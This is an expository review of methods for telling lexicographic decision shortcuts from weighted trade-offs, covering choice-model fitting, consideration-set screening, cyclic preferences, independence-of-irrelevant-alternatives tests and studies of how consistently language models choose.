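Here *J*(*S*) is the smallest number of contradictions for any list made from the set of aspects *S*, and *c*(*S*∖*i*, *i*) is the number of contradictions that aspect *i* adds when it comes after all the others in *S*. Sixteen aspects form 65,536 sets. The program took 1.85 seconds per person on a laptop, while trying every list would have taken more than 900,000 years.

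In a small example, the program analyzes a chooser who doesn't follow a lexicographic rule. This chooser gives three cues weights of .4, .3 and .2 and ranks four options without error.

| Rank | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | no | yes | yes | .5 |
| 2nd | yes | no | no | .4 |
| 3rd | no | yes | no | .3 |
| 4th | no | no | yes | .2 |

No cue can head the list, because cue 1 would put the second option above the first, cue 2 would put the third above the second, and cue 3 would put the fourth above both the second and the third. Rejecting a cue instead of accepting it doesn't help. The simple procedure therefore correctly stops at once. The dynamic program continues and finds two equally good lists, which order the cues 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. Each list agrees with five of the six pairs, so a lexicographic list can reproduce 83% of a weigher's comparisons.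 The data don't determine whether cue 1 or cue 2 should come first.

### Smartphones and computers

A better test is whether the list predicts new choices. Yee and colleagues asked 339 students to judge 32 smartphones that varied on seven attributes, or 16 aspects. About half the students ranked all 32 phones. The others first picked the phones they would consider, usually six or seven, and ranked only those. After an unrelated puzzle task, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones. Their second study reused data from 201 people who had rated 16 computers described by 13 yes/no attributes, then rated four more.

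The main alternative was a weighted sum, fitted with a logit model that estimates each person's weights partly from other people's data. A weighted sum can produce the same choices as a lexicographic rule if the weights fall steeply enough from one aspect to the next, so Yee and colleagues also fitted a constrained version in which no aspect could have more than four times the weight of any other. The table shows how well each model predicted the new rankings. "First choices" counts how often the model picked the person's favourite out of four.

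| | Lexicographic by aspects | Free weighted sum | Constrained weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, pairs | 74.5% | 74.3% | about 70% |
| Smartphones, first choices | 59.7% | 54.9% | about 49% |
| Computers, pairs | 79.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% |
| Computers, first choices | 68.6% | 69.2% | 55.2% |

The lexicographic model predicted pairs better than the constrained sum for 56% of the smartphone group and 58% of the computer group, and worse for 43% and 25%. This is weak evidence against trade-offs, because the constraint also excludes many people who make them. For someone who doesn't care about a computer's colour, the weight on colour should be zero, but the constraint keeps it to at least a quarter of the weight on the most important attribute. The lexicographic model predicted first choices of phones better than the unconstrained weighted sum did, but it predicted pairs of computers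 worse. Yee and colleagues call their description "paramorphic", in Hoffman's sense, and say only that people rank products as if they followed the rule.

The results also depended on how people gave their answers. The lexicographic model beat the constrained sum for 62% of the people who ranked all 32 phones, but for only 50% of those who first picked out the ones they would consider. Ranking 32 phones is tedious and may push people towards a shortcut. It also produces 496 ordered pairs per person, compared with an average of 183 in the other group, so the algorithm may simply have had more data.

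The results can depend heavily on which lexicographic rules the search includes. Jedidi and Kohli (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, found that two thirds of the people in a study of personal computers used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard kind. *Randomized Algorithms*, a later paper, replaces the search through separate orders with a continuous problem. On data about tablet computers, the lexicographic rules it inferred for individuals predicted choices substantially better than a greedy algorithm's rules or a logit model did.

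Most surveys ask each person too few questions to fit a rule to that person alone. *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2008) therefore sorts people into clusters and estimates one lexicographic rule per cluster, using an algorithm that finds the clusters and the rules together. Jedidi and Kohli applied the algorithm to data from a television manufacturer and compared its predictions with those of a logit model that also sorts people into clusters. The limits on separating pooled types also apply here, so a cluster may not correspond to any real group of like-minded people.

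### Screened out or valued little

Many people facing a long list of products first discard most of them with a few cutoffs and then compare what is left more carefully. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, built a model with both stages. In a logit version, the probability of choosing option *j* is

$$P(j)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j \text{ fails the screen}\\[4pt] \dfrac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_{k\ \text{passes}}e^{V_k}} & \text{if } j \text{ passes}\end{cases}$$

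where *V<sub>j</sub>* is the option's weighted total. The analyst sees only the final choices and estimates the cutoffs and the weights together. Gilbride and Allenby applied their model to choices among six cameras, with the option of taking none. They estimated that 92% of people had used a non-compensatory screen, and that most of these people had screened on a single attribute.

Screening is hard to detect from choices because an unchosen option may have failed the screen, or it may have passed and scored badly. Suppose the drug model has turned down a drug with 3% side effects in all 40 questions that included it. The model may have a cutoff below 3%. But if it weighs every attribute and would choose that drug 1% of the time, it still has a .99<sup>40</sup>, or 67%, chance of turning the drug down all 40 times. Because the choices fit both explanations, the estimated share of screeners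 depends heavily on the assumed form of the statistical model, such as how the random errors are distributed.

Improving the rejected drug in other respects distinguishes a weigher from a screener faster than asking more questions of the same kind. In a logit model, a drug chosen 1% of the time against one rival trails by ln 99, or about 4.6 points. If better success rates and a lower price add 4.6 points to its total, a weigher will choose it half the time, while a screener will still never choose it. An attribute that never takes extreme values in the data can't provide this evidence, which is a common problem with records of real purchases. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* gives a method for choosing questions that are informative about both stages at once.

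Varying which options are on offer also helps. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) studies a model in which people differ only in which products they consider. The model implies that, for any two products, withdrawing either one raises the other's share by the same amount. If shares follow this pattern, an analyst who has seen enough different sets of products can work out how common each consideration set is. The result depends on leaving out the second stage, so it can't show how much of a product's low share comes from low value. A variable such as an option's position in a long list can help to separate the two stages if it affects whether people notice the option but not what they think of it.

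Researchers can also ask people directly which options they would consider. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, review studies that did so and report that people find the question easy. But people end up with smaller sets when they mark the products they would consider than when they mark the ones they would reject. The answers also don't always distinguish between rules, since a person who sorts products lexicographically and keeps everything above a certain point can end up with the same set as one who applies a conjunctive screen.

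Accuracy figures for these models also need a baseline. If people consider only 20% of the products, a model that predicts they will consider none is right 80% of the time. Even random guesses that match the 20% rate are right 68% of the time. Across the studies that Hauser and colleagues reviewed, non-compensatory models often predicted better than constrained weighted sums, but an unconstrained weighted sum was hard to beat.

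### Learning how each attribute counts

Newer methods assume less about the rule and learn more of it from the data. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, want AI systems that act on people's behalf to reach decisions in the way those people do. They start from four conditions on how someone chooses between two options:

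- The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- The odds between a first and a third option follow from the odds between the first and second and between the second and third.
- Every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair of options.
- The effect of changing two attributes follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

From these they prove that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* must have the form

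$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\sigma\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(x_i)-h_i(y_i)\right]\right)$$

where *σ* is an S-shaped function and each *h<sub>i</sub>* is a curve that turns an attribute's value into points. The algorithm learns the curves. A flat curve means that the person ignores the attribute, and a curve with one sudden step means that the person only checks whether the value exceeds a threshold. A looser version of the last condition lets one attribute change the curves of the others.

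Cousins and colleagues tested this on people's judgments about which of two patients should get a kidney. One study had 15 people and the other had 40, and the algorithm learned a separate model for each person from 70% of their answers. It predicted the remaining answers with 90% accuracy in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic regression and 83% and 79% for decision trees. Its main advantage over regression was that its curves showed more about how people decided. For one participant, having any dependants counted almost as much as having several, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Regression showed neither pattern, though it was nearly as accurate for that participant (76% against 78%).

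Nobody knows how that participant was actually choosing, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated choosers with known rules. One simulated chooser gave a patient one point each for having dependants, having waited more than six years, and gaining more years of life than the other patient. The learned curves rose at the first dependant and at six years, matching the rule. The last point is harder to capture because it depends on comparing the two patients, while each curve applies to one patient at a time.

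So the method can find simplifications of single attributes, but it is less suited to testing whether one attribute can outweigh another. Because it adds up points, it can represent a lexicographic rule only as a weighted sum with very steep curves. Its first three conditions imply that every option has a single score, which rules out the circular choices that a lexicographic semiorder can produce. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose in circles, and describe their conditions as closer to how people would ideally want to decide.

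A model with the wrong form can still predict very well. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) found this with simulated choosers in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*. The choosers used five choice rules, including a weighted sum and a lexicographic semiorder that ignored differences below 0.2 on attributes running from 0 to 1. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a generalized additive model, a neural network and a Gaussian process (a flexible method that assumes similar questions get similar answers) on each chooser's answers. They then tested the models on 1,500 new questions and repeated everything ten times. They scored predictions by BIC, where lower is better and pure guessing would get roughly 2,100.

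With 10 to 100 training questions about four attributes, the generalized additive model predicted the lexicographic semiorder best, with an average score of 514 (lower is better). It learns one smooth curve per attribute and adds up the results, much as Cousins and colleagues' model does, so it can't represent the semiorder exactly. With 300 training questions and between 2 and 15 attributes, the neural network did best, at 390. The best score for choosers who used a weighted sum was worse, at 691, but those choosers answered partly at random, which the semiorder users mostly did not. All four models predicted the semiorder less accurately as the number of attributes grew, scoring 49% to 92% higher at 15 attributes than at two.

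Cao and colleagues also applied the models to 822 people who each made 16 choices between energy policies, using ten choices for training and six for testing. The neural network and logistic regression most often predicted five or six of the six test choices correctly. The network had the better average BIC (13.4 against 17.5), but the regression's BIC was undefined for 78% of people because the regression had predicted at least one answer with complete certainty. The models' only task in both parts of the study was to predict the next choice, so their output did not include which rule a chooser had used.

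### An automated search for theories

In a more ambitious approach, the algorithm proposes new rules and runs its own experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AutoCog. It starts with two theories, each written as a short program that makes choices. One language model designs an experiment for which the two theories predict different choices, and the system recruits participants online. It then compares their choices with choices simulated from each theory, and another language model rewrites or replaces the theory that did worse. In all the experiments, people chose between two products based on expert ratings and knew how reliable each expert was.

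Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated choosers who used take-the-best, tallying or the weighted additive rule, and gave it the other two rules as its starting theories. After five rounds, the better of its two final theories typically missed the true share of choices for each option by about 5 percentage points, compared with 26 for the starting theories (the square roots of the reported mean squared errors, .0025 and .066). A language model rated how similar the theories' mechanisms were to the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was only .70 without noise, and fell to .53 when the simulated choosers gave the opposite answer in 37.5% of questions. Choosers who relied on a single cue were among the hardest to recover, and AutoCog needed 20 rounds to find theories that behaved like them. Its language models tend to produce mechanisms common in their training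 data, which may explain the difficulty.

AutoCog then started from take-the-best and the weighted additive rule and ran ten experiments with 250 people and yes/no ratings. The winning theory is a weighted sum in which each cue's weight is its validity raised to a power that differs from person to person. A power of 0 makes all weights equal, as in tallying, and a power of 1 uses the validities themselves. A high enough power gives the same choices as take-the-best. With validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, a power of 5 is enough, because the weights become .59, .33, .17 and .08, each larger than the sum of those after it. The theory's predictions were typically off by 10 percentage points. On older data from Hilbig and colleagues, which AutoCog had not used, its mean squared error was .038, compared with .054 for the weighted additive rule, .076 for take-the-best and .078 for tallying.

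The improvement in prediction is real, but it can't settle whether people take shortcuts, because the theory treats a take-the-best user as a weigher with a high power and because the scores compare pooled shares of choices. AutoCog's other final theory, in which people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum, did clearly worse, typically missing by 22 points. That counts against this mixture with these settings, but another mixture of rules might do as well as the winning theory.

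In a second run, the ratings were whole numbers and the starting theories were take-the-best and tallying. AutoCog dropped both within two rounds. It ended with a weighted sum in which each extra point of rating counts for less than the one before, so a rise from 0 to 1 matters more than a rise from 4 to 5. This theory's mean squared error was .018, compared with .138 for the starting theories. Another theory did equally well. In it, people turn each rating into a pass or a fail and then add up the passes, weighted by validity. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the first theory, partly because over half of the second theory's predictions were close to 50%, while people's choices were more decisive.

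They then preregistered their predictions and tested the preferred theory on new people. On questions where the theories disagreed, people's choices matched it 26 to 36 percentage points more often than they matched the weighted additive rule, tallying or take-the-best. When two options had equal leads at different points of the scale, people chose the option whose lead was at the low end 58% of the time. Moving all the ratings up the scale weakened people's preferences as predicted, but only from 77% to 75%. These results are good evidence that people respond less to differences between high ratings. They are less informative about the pass/fail theory, which the preregistered comparison did not include.

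### Close scores, different rules and forecasts

In a follow-up study, two different kinds of rule predicted human responses almost equally well. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran AutoCog for 25 rounds with answers from Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in 160 psychology experiments, instead of from people. This time the best theory was partly lexicographic: the chooser checks the cues in order of validity, stops if one shows a large enough difference, and adds up the weighted cues only if none does. On the ten human experiments with graded ratings, this theory's error was .021, compared with .018 for the weighted sum with diminishing returns. The weighted sum had an advantage, because AutoCog had developed it on those same ten experiments.

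A rule that often stops at one cue and a rule that always adds up every cue can fit the same choices almost equally well. If one rule predicts answers to new questions clearly better than a rival with the same freedom to adapt, the tester can reject the rival in the form tested. The better rule is then the better guide to choices of that kind, but it may not describe the steps the chooser took. A sum with adjustable weights can predict well because it reproduces the choices of someone using a shortcut. A shortcut can also outpredict the sum a chooser really used, because it has fewer numbers to estimate wrongly.

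Two models that predict choices about equally well can lead to different business decisions. Hauser and colleagues describe a study of handheld GPS devices in which a weighted sum was almost as accurate as the best screening model at predicting which devices people would consider. Under the weighted sum, the average person preferred the Magellan brand to Garmin, so changing a device's brand from Garmin to Magellan should have increased its sales. Under the screening model, 88% of people ignored the brand, and of the 12% who screened on it, 82% wanted a Garmin, so the same change should have reduced sales. The forecasts also differed for adding a brighter display and charging $50 more. The weighted sum forecast an 11% gain in market share and the screening model only 2%, because the people who insisted on a bright display also tended to rule out expensive devices.

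## Tests that change the set of options

A fixed weighted sum gives each option a total that depends only on that option. If a chooser uses one, all its choices must fit a single ranking, and its preference between two drugs can't depend on which others are available. A tester can vary which drugs are on offer, without changing the drugs themselves, and look for choices that no single set of totals could produce. Some shortcuts produce such choices, which rule out every fixed weighted sum, including those with very steep weights.

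### Choices that go in a circle

Suppose a shop sells three phones.

| Phone | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 3 | 3 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 |
| Budget | 1 | 1 |

A buyer uses a lexicographic semiorder that compares quality first, with a threshold of 1.5, and settles ties by the lower price. This buyer chooses in a circle, like the employer who compared applicants by IQ and then experience. The buyer takes the standard phone over the premium one and the budget phone over the standard one, but the premium phone over the budget one, because only that last pair has a quality gap large enough to count. Someone who gave each phone a total score and picked the higher one could not make these choices, because if standard scores higher than premium and budget scores higher than standard, budget must score higher than premium.

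Tversky described how a car buyer's preferences might become circular. The buyer starts with the simplest model at $2,089, adds power steering because the extra cost seems negligible, then adds a radio and power brakes for the same reason, and ends up with a $2,593 car. But when comparing that car directly with the simplest one, the buyer would rather have the simplest one and save the $504.

The cycle comes from the threshold. Without it, the phone buyer would always prefer the higher-quality phone. This strict lexicographic rule never produces a cycle because it puts all the options in a single order, like words in a dictionary. A chooser whose choices never form a cycle may therefore still be using a shortcut.

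Circular choices don't prove a shortcut either, because some compensatory rules, such as tallying with graded attributes, also produce them. If three options score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three attributes, each option beats the next on two of the three, and the last beats the first on two as well.

Tversky studied a more general rule, the additive difference model. The chooser compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into points, and adds them up. Suppose a quality gap earns its square in points and each unit of price difference earns 1.5. Between premium and standard, premium gets 1 point for quality and standard gets 1.5 for price, so standard wins. Budget likewise beats standard. Between premium and budget, premium gets 4 points and budget gets 3, so premium wins and the choices form a cycle. Yet the buyer trades off quality against price in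 every comparison. For example, if the price gap between premium and budget grew from 2 to 3, budget would get 4.5 points and win.

Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this model avoids cycles only if points rise in proportion to the difference on every attribute. The model is then equivalent to scoring each option separately by summing over its attributes. A reliable cycle therefore rules out a fixed weighted sum, but it does not show whether the chooser ignored small differences or gave them less than proportional weight.

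### Tversky's gambles and the dispute about them

Choosers vary their answers when a question is repeated, so a tester has to decide what counts as a cycle. Tversky used majority choices, with a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone picks *x* over *y* at least half the time and *y* over *z* at least half the time, they should pick *x* over *z* at least half the time.

His five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in the chances would be easy to ignore. The eight students he had selected from 18 chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose $5.00 at 7/24 over $4.50 at 9/24 in 70% of cases, and $4.50 at 9/24 over $4.00 at 11/24 in 60%, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one in only 15%. In interviews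 afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been consistent.

The spacing of the options affected how often the circular pattern appeared. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles and counted how many showed the pattern in a short session. Thirteen did with the original set, but only six when he widened the gaps between the odds and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. A tester who misjudges the threshold can therefore easily miss a lexicographic semiorder.

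In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated a threshold for each of the 15 students who passed the first session and spaced the applicants' ratings to match. Of all sets of three applicants, 30.7% produced a cycle, close to the 30.2% expected under a lexicographic semiorder and above the 19.9% expected under weak stochastic transitivity.

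Later statisticians disputed the evidence from the gambles. In Tversky's test, the violation was significant for five of the six students who had made circular choices. Davis-Stober and Brown report that it was significant for only one in a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) describes another objection, that Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

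A deeper problem is that a chooser's majority choices can form a cycle even when each choice follows a consistent ranking. For example, a buyer might use three rankings equally often, each listed from best to worst: premium, standard, budget; standard, budget, premium; and budget, premium, standard. This buyer would choose premium over standard, standard over budget, and budget over premium, each two thirds of the time.

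There is a separate test for such mixtures. If the chooser ranks *x* above *y* on some occasions and *y* above *z* on others, the share of occasions on which both hold is at least the sum of the two shares minus 1. On all those occasions *x* must also rank above *z*, so

$$P_{xz} \ge P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$$

where *P<sub>xy</sub>* is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*. By this standard, the student with the 70%, 60% and 15% should have taken the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 30% of the time. That is six choices out of 20 instead of three, a shortfall that could be chance.

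This student was one of the two whom a circular rule described best in Davis-Stober and Brown's reanalysis. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that nobody has produced unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. Two Bayesian reanalyses supported Tversky's conclusion, but they tested only weak stochastic transitivity and did not consider mixtures. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a simplified additive difference model, which can predict cycles or no cycles depending on its settings, to six replications of Tversky's task.

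The dispute has limited bearing on detecting shortcuts. The mixture that best described the other six students combined two rules, always taking the larger prize and always taking the better odds, and each rule uses only one attribute. If the reanalysis is right, these students did not make circular choices, but they still did not weigh prizes against odds.

### Circular choices in language models

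An early test on language models found few cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles, including Tversky's. The study worded each question in six ways, presented each pair in both orders, and repeated everything with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. For each model, set and wording, it then compared weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition with a statistical model that allowed any pattern of choices.

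Of the 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those concerned the mixture condition. Seven came from one model, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. All 11 came from models with chat or instruction training, and six occurred when the question gave odds as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

A model can easily pass these tests for the wrong reasons. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble half the time, which violates neither condition. A model that always chose the gamble with the larger prize would also pass.

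In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less order in newer models. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. They used six sets of acts, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. They calculated the probability of each choice from the models' token scores instead of counting repeated answers. This required switching off step-by-step reasoning, and the results may differ with it on.

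That gave 60 sets of choices, 12 per model. In 36 of them, the majorities fitted a single ranking of the principles, but in only eight, six of them from GPT-5.2, did the model follow its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 cases, and in one case it almost reversed Grok's ranking.

Only 13 of the 60 sets satisfied the mixture condition. This seems to conflict with *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which proposes that cycles in models' choices may arise from pooling several consistent rankings. Part of the conflict may come from how strict the test is. Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities and made no allowance for small deviations, so a model's choices can fail the test even when a mixture predicts them well. For example, if a model picks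 *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* with 99% probability each, it must pick *x* over *z* with at least 98% probability to satisfy the condition, and 97% would fail.

For anyone designing a test, the most useful result from Wasson and colleagues is that averaging can hide failures. When they averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both conditions, and their rankings were nearly the same. Gemini passed the mixture condition on average despite failing it in every one of its 12 sets. Averaging can't do the reverse and turn a pass on this condition into a failure. The Llama study averaged over less, but it did combine the two orders, so its low count of violations may understate how inconsistent those models were.

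### Offering more than two options

Choices between pairs alone also cannot rule out lexicographic semiorders as a class. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, proved that any pattern of such choices, circular or not, fits some lexicographic semiorder. In their construction, the first criterion rates one option good, every option it beats bad, and the rest neutral. It settles only the pairs that contain a good option and a bad one. The second criterion does the same for another option, and so on until every pair is settled.

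Such criteria only restate the choices. Choices between two options can refute a lexicographic semiorder if the tester specifies the criteria in advance, such as quality and price. A tester who leaves the criteria open has to offer sets of three or more options.

Manzini and Mariotti extend the rule to larger sets by elimination. The chooser takes the criteria in order and, at each one, drops every option that some remaining option beats by more than the threshold. With all three phones on offer, the buyer first drops the budget phone, because the premium phone's quality is higher by 2. The other two differ in quality by no more than the threshold, so the buyer compares their prices and takes the standard phone, which is cheaper. If the premium phone, which the buyer did not choose, is no longer on offer, the buyer switches to the budget phone.

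A weighted sum never does this, because the option with the highest total still has the highest total after a losing option is removed. Manzini and Mariotti call the requirement that removing any unchosen option leaves the choice unchanged "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Lexicographic semiorders satisfy only their weaker condition, reducibility, which requires that any collection of choice sets contain two options such that removing one never changes the choice while the other is present. In the phone example, removing the budget phone never changes the choice while the premium phone is available.

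They proved that, with finitely many options and a known choice from every set, a chooser satisfies reducibility if and only if some lexicographic semiorder fits all the choices. Someone who picks *x* over *y* and *x* over *z*, but picks *y* when all three are available, violates reducibility. These choices would rule out every fixed weighted sum and every lexicographic semiorder, whatever the criteria.

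Even a pattern that fits does not show why one option makes another irrelevant. In Manzini and Mariotti's example, a diner may ignore steak tartare in any restaurant that also serves pizza, because pizza on the menu suggests that the kitchen is unsophisticated. The diner isn't comparing the two dishes and may order neither.

### Adding a copy

When choices vary from one occasion to the next, independence of irrelevant alternatives becomes a condition on odds: adding a third option must leave the odds between the first two unchanged. It follows from a rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which each option *i* has a fixed strength *v<sub>i</sub>* and the chooser picks it from a set *S* with probability

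$$P(i \mid S)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S}v_j}$$

The logit choice model has this form, with each option's strength growing exponentially with its weighted total.

Luce's rule predicts that adding a copy of one option makes a chooser less likely to pick the others. If a chooser picks drug A 60% of the time and drug B 40% of the time, and a wholesaler then lists drug B again under another brand name, the strengths become 60, 40 and 40. The rule then predicts that the chooser picks A only 43% of the time, even though the choice is still between the same two drugs. Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, and transport economists know it as the red bus/blue bus problem.

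Elimination by aspects instead predicts that A keeps its 60% and that B and its copy split the remaining 40% equally. The copy has every aspect that B has, so any aspect that eliminates one of them eliminates the other.

The log-odds make the two predictions easy to compare. Let *p* be the probability of choosing A before the copy arrives, so that the log-odds of A against B are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Under Luce's rule, these log-odds do not move, because the ratio of the two strengths is the same. Under elimination by aspects, A still has probability *p* but B has only (1 − *p*)/2, which gives

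$$\ln\frac{p}{(1-p)/2}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln 2$$

When a copy of B is added to a choice between A and B, the log-odds of choosing A over B rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, under elimination by aspects and stay the same under Luce's rule. If choices of B and the copy are counted together, the log-odds of choosing A over either of them stay the same under elimination by aspects. Under Luce's rule they fall by ln 2, because the copy doubles the strength on B's side.

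### The copy test on Jev

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) reports such a test on Jev, an online model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev labeled customer messages by what the customer wanted and news articles by topic. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a separate run. The researchers made 299,463 calls to the model, which cost about $7.

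Before the first measurement, the researchers registered five hypotheses and the rules for deciding each one, and fixed the texts, the added options and the analysis code. They would conclude in favor of Luce's rule or elimination by aspects only if both log-odds matched that rule's predictions within set margins, and would classify any other outcome as intermediate.

Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and such noise makes any shift look larger than it is. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every set of options twice and corrected each squared shift:

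$$y=(\Delta L)^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}$$

Here Δ*L* is the change in the log-odds of A against B after adding an option. *n*<sub>3</sub> is the difference in these log-odds between the two runs with three options, and *n*<sub>2</sub> is the same difference for the two runs with two options. The squared difference between two runs is on average twice the noise variance of one run, so subtracting half of each squared difference from (Δ*L*)<sup>2</sup> leaves, on average, the square of the real shift.

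The copy was a paraphrase of B's label. They ran the same test on two small models for comparison. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then scales the scores to sum to 1. The other uses the probability that the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base gives each label after reading the whole list. The table shows the average change in the log-odds when the paraphrase was added, across the 547 customer messages for which both A and B were serious contenders.

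| | A against B | A against B and the copy together |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0 | −0.69 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | +0.365 | −0.11 |
| Kev-4B | +0.005 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | −0.01 | −0.43 |

Jev's shift of +0.365 is 53% of what elimination by aspects predicts, and the registered rules classify it as "intermediate". The correct label's share fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase received only 12.4% and the original wording 23.6%, instead of equal shares.

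Kev-4B came close to Luce's rule, as any model that scores options separately must. Its pooled log-odds fell by less than 0.69, which would follow if it gave the paraphrase a somewhat lower score than the original. The Qwen system's average shift for A against B was nearly zero, but only because shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A single added option typically moved its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1, far more than in Jev.

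Other added options moved Jev's odds too. A label from an unrelated subject shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 in a typical customer message, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17, even though the label received at most 0.1% of the probability. An option resembling B took probability mainly from B and moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10 on average.

The effect grew with the length of the list. When unrelated labels were used as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1 changes a probability of 70% to about 46% or 86%, depending on the direction. Accuracy changed less, falling from 85.3% to 81.4%. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost entirely removed the dependence on the list, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's usual choice.

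Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev reads the options together, so that each option's score depends on the others. They tested only one version of one model, and the labels had no separate attributes, so the result doesn't show how Jev would weigh safety against benefit. Other studies have found similar failures. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that independence of irrelevant alternatives failed for both models it tested, and that probabilities calculated from two-option questions differed from the measured ones by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. Another 2026 study found that twelve language models made almost perfectly transitive choices, but that adding irrelevant options still shifted them.

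### Trade-offs that also protect A

Jev's result rules out Luce's rule and the ordinary logit model, because under both, adding an option cannot change the odds of choosing A over B. But the result does not show that Jev eliminates options, because a compensatory model that allows for similarity also predicts that a copy of B will take little of A's share.

The best-known model of this kind is the nested logit, which Rajput and colleagues name as a next step. The chooser still gives each option a weighted total, but similar options form a group, and the group competes with A as a whole. If B and an exact copy form a group, the probability of choosing A is

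$$P(A)=\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+\left(2e^{V_B/\mu}\right)^{\mu}}$$

where *V* is an option's total and *μ*, between 0 and 1, measures how separate the members of the group are. The bracketed term equals 2<sup>*μ*</sup> times *e* to the power *V<sub>B</sub>*, so the log-odds of A against the group fall by *μ* ln 2. B receives half the group's share, so the log-odds of A against B alone rise by (1 − *μ*) ln 2. At *μ* = 1 these are Luce's predictions. As *μ* approaches 0, they approach those of elimination by aspects, although the chooser trades off every attribute throughout.

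Nested logit can also account for the unequal split between the two wordings. If the paraphrase is a little less attractive than the original and *μ* is about .17, the model reproduces Jev's average probabilities of 64%, 24% and 12%.

Elimination by aspects can also do this if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the aspects unique to A have a total weight of 100, those shared by both wordings of B have 45, those unique to the original wording have 7.3, and those unique to the paraphrase have 3.8. A chooser using elimination by aspects would pick A 66% of the time before the paraphrase is added. Afterwards, it would pick A 64% of the time, the original wording 24% and the paraphrase 12%. The registered verdict of "intermediate" therefore rules out elimination by aspects only if Jev treated the paraphrase as an exact copy, which Jev evidently did not do.

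To separate the two explanations, the tester has to vary attributes as well as the set of options. With the drug model, the tester could list drug B under two brand names and repeat the earlier series of rising success rates. Under a nested logit model with a positive weight on success, every increase lowers the probability of choosing A, whereas under elimination by aspects only an increase that crosses a cutoff does.

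## Evidence beyond the choice: information search, response time and stated reasons

A weighted sum whose weights fall steeply enough from one cue to the next picks the same options as a lexicographic rule, but the two rules take different steps. With four yes/no cues, someone using the lexicographic rule reads cue 1 for both options and, if they differ, stops after two values, while someone computing the weighted sum reads all eight. When no further choice question would help distinguish the rules, a tester can look for traces of these steps in what the chooser looked at, how long it took to answer, how confident it was and what reasons it gave.

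### Opening hidden cells

An information board hides each value behind a card or a cell on a screen. The chooser opens these one at a time, and the tester records which ones are opened and in what order. Payne and colleagues used Mouselab, a well-known computer version. Glöckner explains that someone using take-the-best should compare the options cue by cue, while someone using an equal-weight rule should open every cell for one option before turning to the other.

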